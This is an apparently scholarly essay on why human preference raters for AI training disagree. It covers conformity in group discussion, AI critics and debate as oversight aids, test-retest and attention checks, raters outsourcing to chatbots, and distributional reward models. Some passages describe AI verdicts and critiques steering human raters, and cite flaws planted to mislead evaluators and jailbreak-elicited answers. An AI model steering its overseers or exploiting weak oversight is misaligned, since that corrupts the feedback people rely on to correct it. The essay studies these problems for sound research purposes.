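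Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only "discerning" workers, those whose own justifications were written at a high reading level. Arguments raised this group's accuracy from 63% to 78%, and the full system reached 84%, compared with 64% for the best method of combining independent votes at the same cost. The filter makes sense for a question with a right answer, but in preference annotation it would exclude people who write simply, even though writing skill has no bearing on whether someone's values should count.

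### Evidence or conformity?

A rater can also change her verdict because she dislikes being the only one who disagrees, or assumes two people are more likely to be right than one. Both experimental designs limit these influences. MicroTalk shows one opposing argument and no vote count, although it never shows an argument for the worker's own side. In the group discussions, workers used pseudonyms, could declare a case irresolvable, and did not see one another's final verdicts until they had submitted their own.

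But Schaekermann and colleagues also offered a 50-cent bonus for each case where the whole group chose the expert's answer. A dissenter who was sure she was right would earn nothing by holding out against two people who would not change their answers, so she had a reason to guess which answer the group would settle on.

To test for conformity, the researchers looked at 136 groups that had started out split two to one. About half settled on the original majority's answer. The researchers conclude that their design discouraged groupthink, but the other half includes both groups that the dissenter won over and groups that never agreed. We also have no evidence that groups free of social pressure would side with the majority half the time.

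Counting how often two people gave way to one would be more useful. Suppose Omar is in a group with two people who both stopped reading before the dose. If he points to the last paragraph and both switch to the short answer, conformity can't explain the change, because they moved away from the majority. If Omar gives way to them instead, the researcher should ask what he learned from them. If he can't name anything, he has probably deferred to them.

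Experts can reach complete agreement without revealing why they first disagreed. *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which three technologists classified 1,920 half-minute stretches of sleep recordings by stage of sleep. They disagreed on 29% of the stretches. They then discussed 30 of the disputed stretches in person and agreed on all 30, although they had the option of calling a case irresolvable. One technologist's original verdicts matched the agreed ones hardly better than chance (kappa 0.02). That technologist may often have been wrong at first, or may often have given way in the discussion.

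The recorded conversations are more informative than the final verdicts. Experts often disagreed because they had set their screens to different vertical scales, which made the same brain waves look different. In three cases, verdicts depended on how many times an expert had gone through the recording, because patterns near the end helped to interpret earlier ones. An expert who had gone through it only once lacked evidence that her colleagues had. Specific, checkable causes like these are a better sign of missed evidence than unanimity is.

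Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran more detailed controls with AI models as judges. Seven models decided whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after seeing the other six models' verdicts and reasons. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Shu then repeated the second step but gave the models less information.

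| What the AI judges saw before answering again | Rise in unanimity, as a share of the rise after full debate |
|---|---|
| The others' verdicts and reasons | 100% |
| The others' verdicts without reasons | 91.5% |
| Nothing from the others | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |

Most of the convergence therefore happened without any argument. These percentages can't be applied to people, and the comparison left out many contested items because some models gave unreadable answers to them. But the experiment exposes a weakness in the evidence from human groups. Schaekermann and colleagues found that seeing other people's votes did not improve accuracy, but accuracy would also stay the same if people conformed and gave up right and wrong answers equally often. Researchers should compare how many people change their verdicts, and in which direction, as well as how many are right.

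They should also keep the first, independent votes. In Shu's experiment, at least one judge dissented from about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts before the debate, but by the end every wrong verdict was unanimous.

### From human arguments to AI critics

Finding somebody who noticed the decisive passage is difficult, and on some items nobody did. An AI critic can look for flaws in every answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, showed that written critiques from a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reported that OpenAI's critic models caught more bugs in AI-written code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs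 that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these while catching about as many real bugs as the critic alone.

Critics have one clear advantage over discussion: they can check answers that everyone agrees on, while discussion normally starts only when people disagree. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined sets of ten attempts by an AI model at office tasks in banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts gave the same value for an item, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they differed, at least one gave the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. Human raters may share fewer mistakes than ten runs of one model.

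A critique can also draw attention away from a flaw. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which some developers started from a ChatGPT review and others worked without one. On average, ChatGPT missed more than half of the problems the researchers had planted, and its reviews did not help developers find more of them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) sums up what appears to be the same experiment. The AI reviews redirected developers' attention and led them to report more minor problems, but not more serious ones. If an AI critic tells Ruth that the long answer repeats itself and uses too many headings, she may spend her time checking those complaints and never get to the dose.

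### Showing evidence without a verdict

The clearest comparison between helping people notice evidence and steering them comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained an AI model to search the web, select quotations, reason about them and judge whether a sentence was accurate. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of online raters. The most important comparison uses 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence and judged only 60.5% correctly.

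Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help. The reason is clear once the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct, no significant change |
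| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly less accurate than with no help |
| Two cases arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI selected the quotations in both the second and third versions, and the quotations alone did no detectable harm when the AI's verdict was wrong. The harm in the third version therefore seems to come from the AI's reasoning and verdict, which swayed raters even when they could read the evidence themselves. A verdict shown alone did not significantly mislead raters, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

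Jain and colleagues repeated part of the experiment once the pool of raters had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall on the uncertain sentences. One would expect this if experienced raters find most of the evidence themselves but still defer to a confident verdict.

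Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 items. In one condition, an AI offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and raters did not see which one it preferred. On questions the AI got wrong on its own, the majority answer of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On questions the AI got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

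Steering is not the only possible explanation, because Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a lack of information can't fully explain the result. When the AI's favourite answer was wrong and another answer on the screen was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one on a test about detecting lies by AI models, and 16% did on a test about values. The rest may not have read all three reasons, or they may have found the reason for the wrong answer more convincing.

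Another study suggests that people are harder to steer once they have their own ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rating teaching videos checked AI assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The low figure for wrong assessments is reassuring, because catching an AI's mistake is no reason to change one's own rating. The low figure for correct assessments is harder to judge, because the experts may already have agreed with them.

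Critiques can also make people agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a research paper from one shared AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. That is only one paper and four people, but the same thing could plausibly happen at scale, because a shared critique gives everyone the same list of strengths and weaknesses. Anything missing from that list is likely to be missing from every verdict.

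### AI consultants that look for the crux

Another way to use AI is to have two models work out where they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this with debate, in which two AI models defend opposite answers before a judge. In the collaborative version, the two models try to identify the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They have up to five rounds, and a weaker AI model judges the result.

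The judge was right 62.1% of the time after the two models collaborated, 49.2% after they debated, and 57.0% after reading arguments they had written independently. The questions were difficult multiple-choice ones where exactly one model in the pair had started with the right answer. For one of the two pairs, though, independent arguments worked better than collaboration, at 59.3% against 56.5%. Adopting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%.

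No human raters took part, and the judge had little influence. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the answer they agreed on 605 times out of 607. When both models agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never corrected it. The extra accuracy came mainly from the models correcting each other, so the experiment barely tests whether a crux helps a judge notice evidence.

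The idea could still be useful for human raters if the models reported the crux and left out the consensus. The models could tell Ruth and Omar that the answers give different doses, and quote a medical source for the right one. They could tell Ines and Paul that the dose is wrong and that the remaining question is how much this matters. If the models also gave a winner they agreed on, and raters adopted it as readily as the AI judge did, the votes would no longer show the value disagreement, even though nobody's values had changed.

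### A control for critiques

The irrelevant cue described earlier is not enough on its own to show whether a critique helped raters notice something or steered their votes, because a critique combines a location, some facts and an opinion. A researcher could record each rater's first vote on the fever question and then randomly assign the raters to four groups. Suppose that 60% of raters in each group reject the long answer at first.

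| What raters see before voting again | Share who now reject the long answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 62% |
| "The last paragraph gives this dose. The recommended dose is a tenth of that." | 80% |
| The same two sentences, plus "The short answer is clearly better." | 88% |
| Only "The short answer is clearly better." | 70% |

In this invented example, looking again changes the total by two points. The facts add another 18, and the opinion adds eight more with or without the facts. The eight points the opinion adds when raters also have the facts are the best measure of steering, since those raters already know about the dose. An opinion given without the facts might send some raters back to the text, where they find the dose themselves. Asking everyone afterwards what dose the answer gave would show how often that happened.

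Like a cue, the facts can carry a hint. Another group should therefore see an equally specific but trivial correction, such as that the answer recommends a glass of water every hour when the usual advice is every two hours.

Such an experiment should include some answers with no serious flaw, and the critic should confidently claim that each of these has one. A rater who has learned to check will look for the mistake, fail to find it and keep her vote. If she changes her vote anyway, the false claim has swayed her, and the developer should give less weight to her other changes of mind.

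## Repeated ratings and attention checks

Researchers can also give a rater the same item twice without telling her anything new. If her verdict changes, she may have read carelessly once, or she may have no firm opinion. Researchers rarely run this test-retest check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, only 56 of which reported one.

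The check takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that it can add errors, for example when tired raters relax their standards. In an interview for *Data Annotation as Measurement*, one practitioner said that people's understanding of a question changes as they work through the data, so the second verdict may be better.

### How far people differ from themselves

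For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with 21 AI models and scored the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. Sometimes two models gave one person exactly the same answer, so that person scored the same text twice. In 44 such cases, the two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 35.4 points.

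Imprecise use of the slider therefore explains little of the disagreement between people. But nearly all of these repeated answers were shown at the same time, so raters could see that they were identical. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a harder test, in which raters saw pairs of AI answers again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. So raters can be quite consistent, at least on some tasks.

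### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't reflect preferences. They start from survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. People give these answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A person with a constructed preference does weigh something, but forms her view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

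For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched this dataset and PRISM for similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

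Both totals overstate the problem. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the prompts were identical but the AI's answers differed, so raters had good reason to score them differently. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues also judged more harmful.

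The stronger evidence is 44 exact repeats from PRISM, in which a person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt again, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points.

| How the researchers classed the case | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: there is nothing to have a preference about | 25 | "Hello", to which the AI replied with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
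| Constructed preference: people can reasonably judge the answer in several ways | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement failure: the rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

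PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers tested whether wording affects scores. They considered three of the seven prompt pairs equivalent, but in 16.7% of the ratings of those pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to the first prompt and 0 to the second. The first asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and raise its reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

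### What the rater may have noticed the second time

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 repeats by the content of each item because they had no record of how anyone read it. One person gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container that people hide for others to find. The researchers called this a non-attitude because nothing in the answer could explain the gap. But the rater could have skimmed the answer on one of the two occasions.

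The paper attributes a rating to careless reading when a rater gave a decent score to an answer that only repeated the prompt, since nobody who had read the answer would score it that way. If a rater skimmed the answer about Kanye West, her scores would show no such obvious mistake, and her case would count as a constructed preference. So careless reading could account for many more than four of the 44 cases.

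The scores may have other causes too. PRISM showed up to four answers to an opening prompt at once, so the same greeting could have been the best on one screen and the worst on another. After the opening prompt, it showed two answers from the same model, which could turn out identical. In one of the 44 cases, a reply to a user who had thanked the AI for advice was scored 100 and 50. The same person is unlikely to have had that exchange twice, so the two copies probably appeared together. In four of the nine PRISM cases that the paper prints, one score is 50, the middle of the scale. If the sliders started there, some raters may not have moved one of them.

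The reactor example is also less clear than it looks. Raters scored the first prompt 79.6 on average and the second 64.7, while the averages for the other two "equivalent" pairs differed by at most about a point, so many raters reacted to the same difference in wording. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar prompts in PluriHarms may differ in harmfulness by design. Alternatively, raters may have missed something in the second prompt, which begins like a question about getting more power from a reactor and mentions the shutdown system only at the end. A rater who stopped halfway, or who didn't know what boron does in a reactor, could sincerely give it a 0.

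Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classes are interpretations and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. They also acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only inconsistent ratings. But their evidence does establish that some people give very different scores to the same text.

### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the 100-point swings in the ratings. Li and colleagues had already excluded 8 of 108 people for failing any of three attention checks, which told them to choose a score within a range such as 40 to 60. The remaining raters averaged 92 on three plainly harmful prompts and 7 on three harmless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention should have affected these scores too.

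This reply is evidence against random clicking, but not against skimming. A skimmer will judge the plain items correctly, because seeing the words "car bomb" is enough, but will misjudge prompts where the danger lies in a single phrase, such as the reactor prompts. There were also too few checks to catch occasional lapses. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of passing all three, while someone who misreads one item in five has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

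Their other argument is that the type of inconsistency varied with the type of content. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, while none of the four on value-laden topics were. But they had used the content to decide what counted as a non-attitude, so their own rules produced much of this pattern.

A researcher could test the objection by hiding each answer after the rating and asking the rater to describe it. If she describes the Kanye West answer correctly both times and still scores it 87 and 54, she probably did not miss anything. If she describes it correctly only once, the scores may differ because she misread it the other time.

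### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judged content 13 points less harmful on the 100-point scale, and that filtering them out flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If so, inconsistent ratings make a dataset more permissive, in addition to adding noise that averages out.

However, these results measure each rater's consistency across different prompts on the same theme, not across two ratings of the same item. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in random groups of prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a high ratio as inconsistent.

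Suppose five prompts about medicines range from how to store them to how to poison a relative. One rater finds the whole subject alarming and gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100. Another gives 0, 10, 40, 80 and 100. If their other scores vary equally, the second rater will count as less consistent, even though she seems to have read the prompts more closely and might give the same scores a month later. The 13-point gap could therefore arise because people who object to whole subjects give higher scores.

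Another problem with the 18.6% figure is that it seems to add two separate results together. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11 prompts. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, especially in a dataset that concentrates on borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models that developers train on such data.

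### Mistakes that people repeat

A real test-retest check avoids the problem with themes, but it can't detect a habitual oversight. If Ruth skipped the last paragraph every time, a consistency filter would still keep her.

Consistent ratings also can't show whether raters understand a question the same way, because each rater can consistently apply a different meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether some groups respond to particular items differently from others.

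The opposite mistake is also possible. For choices between two options, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a rater who matches her own earlier verdicts only about half the time is probably giving non-attitudes. However, this rule would also exclude or give less weight to raters who firmly reject false doses when they notice them but often miss them, like the hasty group, who matched their own earlier verdicts 52% of the time.

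For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But if a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, her 80% self-agreement rate has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. That is precise enough to identify someone who votes at random, but not to rank the other raters.

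### Attention checks, gold questions and timing

Most developers rely on cheaper checks, which test whether a rater is making an effort.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to choose a particular label | Clicking without reading | Skipping part of a long answer |
| A gold question, which has a known answer | Random votes and misunderstood tasks | Oversights on harder items, and raters who share the answers |
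| A minimum response time | Votes too fast for anyone to have read the item | Slow but incomplete reading |
| A written reason for the vote | Raters with nothing to say about the item | Evidence that the reason doesn't mention, and reasons that an AI wrote |

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a typical attention check. Three of the 30 posts in each bundle told the rater which label to select, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. Ruth would pass because each instruction is a separate, short post. A developer could catch her by putting the instruction in the last paragraph of a long answer. She would then learn to read last paragraphs, so the check would work best if used once, near the end of the job.

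Gold questions have a similar weakness, because developers want questions whose answers are beyond dispute. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a method for selecting preference questions with highly certain answers. Such questions are sensible for deciding whom to pay, but the flaws in their answers will tend to be ones that everyone notices. If raters split on a pair of answers because half of them missed a false dose, the pair would not look certain enough to be selected.

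*Play Favorites* (2025) included answers that the researchers had deliberately made bad in some respect, as attention checks. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed to give these answers low scores and had other people redo their work. Accuracy on the checks was over 97% in the final data, partly because the work of the raters who failed had been replaced.

Most raters can fail even an obvious attention check when there is a lot to read. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of online workers passed a check that the researchers designed to be simple and visible, despite a bonus for passing. Two AI models passed it. The researchers concluded that online workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgments. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one project, and it is unclear whether the workers were lazy or overwhelmed. Either way, a developer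 can't assume raters have noticed a flaw just because it is easy to see.

### Raters who let an AI answer

If AI models can pass attention checks, a pass no longer shows that a person read anything. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of participants recruited through Prolific and 83.7% of those recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases or tell whether an AI had written an answer or only polished it.

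Screening out fast responses would not have helped identify the suspected AI users. They took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the other participants, a difference that could be due to chance. A multiple-choice question about an explanatory paragraph worked better. Of the suspected users, 67.4% answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. The leading AI models of the time all got it right, so Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions themselves.

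That combination would be particularly misleading in preference annotation. Suppose Ruth votes for the long answer after reading half of it, then asks a chatbot to write her reason. The chatbot detects the dosage error and writes that the answer is the more useful one despite it. A researcher who reads this will conclude that Ruth knew about the error and preferred the answer anyway, as Ines did.

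Trying to block AI use has side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they found no AI use among 50 people they had asked not to use it, but they had suspected only four of 50 people without the request. They collected these data before browser-operating AI agents were widely available, so the figures are weak evidence about raters who hand the whole task to an agent.

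### Whom the filters remove

Checks remove people who make no effort, but they can also remove people with unusual opinions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a project in which raters judged whether German TikTok comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded one candidate who had passed the attention checks, because the candidate's agreement with the others was very low (kappa = 0.13). The candidate may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what is negative.

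Filters can also favour one side of a dispute. The attention checks in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, were items that raters should have marked "Not at all harmful". Someone who chose that label every time would pass, so the researchers also flagged people who chose it very often. The flagged group could include both idle raters and people who sincerely see little harm in most images, so the researchers reviewed each flagged rater by hand, using details such as the time spent on each item. Removing every flagged rater without this review would make the remaining group stricter on average. Filtering PluriHarms by the consistency ratio also leaves a stricter group.

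Measures against AI use may most affect people working in a second language. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* used software that flagged anyone who selected and copied text, and discarded the flagged ratings. A rater who copied an unfamiliar word into a dictionary would lose her rating even though she was reading carefully. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a preference dataset from several countries, required raters to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality checks, and suspected use of AI to write the explanations was one ground for removal. Such a check could confuse a rater who read both answers closely but used AI to correct her grammar with one who read neither answer.

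## What a feedback pipeline should do with a disagreement

How a developer should handle a split vote depends on why it asked people to vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, they report on something that doesn't depend on the designers, such as whether a dose is correct or whether a community would find a word offensive. Under authority, they decide as representatives of the public, which gives the developer a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

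### Ruth and Ines in each role

Ruth voted for the long answer because she missed the false dose. Ines saw it and voted for the same answer anyway.

| What the raters are for | What to do about Ruth's vote | What to do about Ines's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the designers' judgment | Correct it | Overrule it if the designers would not forgive the dose |
| Reporting facts | Ask someone who knows the right dose | Record that she thinks the dose is wrong, and ignore which answer she prefers |
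| Reporting a community's views | Show her the dose and ask again | Keep it as part of the spread of opinion |
| Deciding for the public | Show her the dose and ask again | Count it under the panel's voting rule |

Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, an OpenAI project from 2022. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This filter could remove both Ruth and Ines, which is fine if the aim is to copy the designers' judgment. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, removing Ines works against that aim. Agreement scores are a reasonable check on raters who report facts, but nobody should expect a representative sample of the public to agree about matters of taste.

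A developer studying a community's views must decide which views it wants. If it wants to predict which answer hurried users will click, Ruth's first vote is useful data, because many users will stop reading where she did. If it wants to know which answer people would choose for their child, it needs the vote she casts after learning about the dose.

Many rating tasks mix these roles without saying so. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could interpret this according to company policy, community standards or her own opinion. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little. He mainly recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. He treats whether a medication dose is correct as a question of fact, whether the tone should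 be excited or neutral as mostly the designers' decision, and whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy as a matter for representatives.

Splitting the fever question this way settles whether the dose is wrong, but not how much a wrong dose should count against a warm and clear answer. Coyne accepts that somebody must still weigh the dimensions against each other, and that the developer must choose a role for that decision too. The developer could reasonably keep this decision for itself and rule that an answer with a dangerous error always loses, since the developer remains responsible if a child is harmed. Ines's preferences would still count for tone and length.

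### Correcting votes without steering them

Even if Ruth votes as a representative of the public, a developer that respects her authority has a reason to show her the dose. She voted for an answer she thought was safe. Like a voter who misreads a ballot paper, she didn't know what she was choosing between, so her vote doesn't show whether she would prefer a warm answer with a tenfold overdose to a dull, correct one. The developer has no reason to change her vote for her, because she might agree with Ines once she has seen the dose.

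One objection is that whoever chooses the evidence can influence how raters vote. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to write long answers because they keep people on the site. It could show raters every fault in the short answers and none in the long ones, without telling them anything false. Coyne warns that designers suppress the independence that gives raters authority when they choose raters who agree with them, train raters on worked examples or override their judgments. Choosing which evidence raters see could also suppress that independence, and it would be less visible.

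One reply is that leaving Ruth alone is not neutral either, because developers already influence raters when they decide how long the answers are, how the page looks and whether to pay by the hour or by the item. This reply is correct but weak, because it shows only that some influence is unavoidable. Giving raters more time would be less intrusive than showing them evidence, but it may not be enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people evaluating AI summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time.

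A better reply is to limit what the developer can do. The developer can search both answers equally hard for problems, show raters only quotations and sourced facts, give no verdict, and publish the votes from before and after raters see the evidence. It can also let someone else choose the evidence. Coyne compares authoritative raters to independent agencies, which governments set up but don't directly control. An outside body could choose the passages, or the raters on each side could nominate what the other side should see. Omar would then nominate the dose, and Ines might nominate the advice about when to call a doctor.

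None of this removes the problem completely, since somebody still has to decide which true facts are worth a rater's time. The objection is a good argument against letting a developer pick the evidence freely, but it gives little reason to keep the dose from Ruth.

### What reward models learn from split votes

Current methods mostly work with ratings that have already been collected. One of the standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when raters had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 points apart when most raters called a tie. So the model scored strongly contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

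The proposed alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. One version predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's score. It treats the difference between two answers' scores as a bell curve, and the area under each part of the curve gives the predicted share of raters who call the pair a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these shares fit the individual votes. The model flags a pair as contested when the spreads are large compared with the gap between the means.

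Another version predicts the share of raters who will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive the answer is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. If it predicts that 60% of raters will give an answer a 1 and 40% will give it a 5, the result is 0.24. If it predicts 2% and 50%, the result is only 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each model identified strongly contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

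| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Share of raters giving each score | Not applicable | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the better Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16 on each dataset. It predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as the standard models. But an AUROC of 0.648 means that it ranks about 35 in every 100 such comparisons wrongly. A developer could use it to choose which items to examine, but not to settle what happened on any of them.

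Newer methods describe the spread in more detail. Pairwise votes can't determine both the mean and the spread, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels for each answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict distributions with several peaks, which appear more often on answers that divide human raters.

### Why a richer model still learns oversights

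Suppose everyone in the hasty group who notices the false dose rates the long answer 1, and everyone who misses it rates the answer 5. In the divided group, everyone notices the dose, but 60% rate the answer 1 while 40% forgive the error and rate it 5. A distributional model predicts the same two peaks for both groups. It correctly predicts that people disagree about answers like this one, but a developer who reads the peaks as two points of view will be wrong about the hasty group.

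The developer's next step can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested examples from training or handling them specially. Removing the fever pair would also remove the votes of everyone who noticed the false dose. Siththaranjan and colleagues made their distributional model cautious by penalising answers whose scores varied widely, and this made it much less likely to prefer answers produced by jailbreaks (prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules). The same caution would penalise the answer with the false dose, whichever group had voted, but it would also penalise a joke that most people love and a few find silly.

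Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains in general terms why better modelling of votes doesn't help. He separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are nearly equal in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In his model, the log odds that a rater chooses one answer are

log odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better that answer would seem after full consideration, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing longer answers. If η is 0, a 60/40 split gives log odds of 0.41. This could mean a gap of 0.41 with an attention level of 1, or a gap of 4.1 with an attention level of 0.1. The votes reveal only the product.

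Xing also proves that when the signal is weak, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²). If attention halves, a developer needs four times as many votes, and if attention is zero, no number of votes is enough. It therefore makes more sense to spend money on getting raters to notice hidden flaws than on hiring more raters.

He suggests recording response times, which can add information that votes don't provide. When 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, their response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But those people could see both bars, whereas Ruth has no reason to hesitate over a flaw she never saw.

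### Keeping groups of raters separate

A spread of ratings doesn't show who holds which opinion. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) describes a system that predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system draws suitable raters from the dataset and combines their predicted verdicts. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition to show how often the result would change.

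Eighteen moderators of online communities specified juries for judging toxic comments, using a system that predicts each juror's rating. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members that the dataset would have provided by default, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone. Unlike majority voting, the system makes the choice of whose opinion counts explicit.

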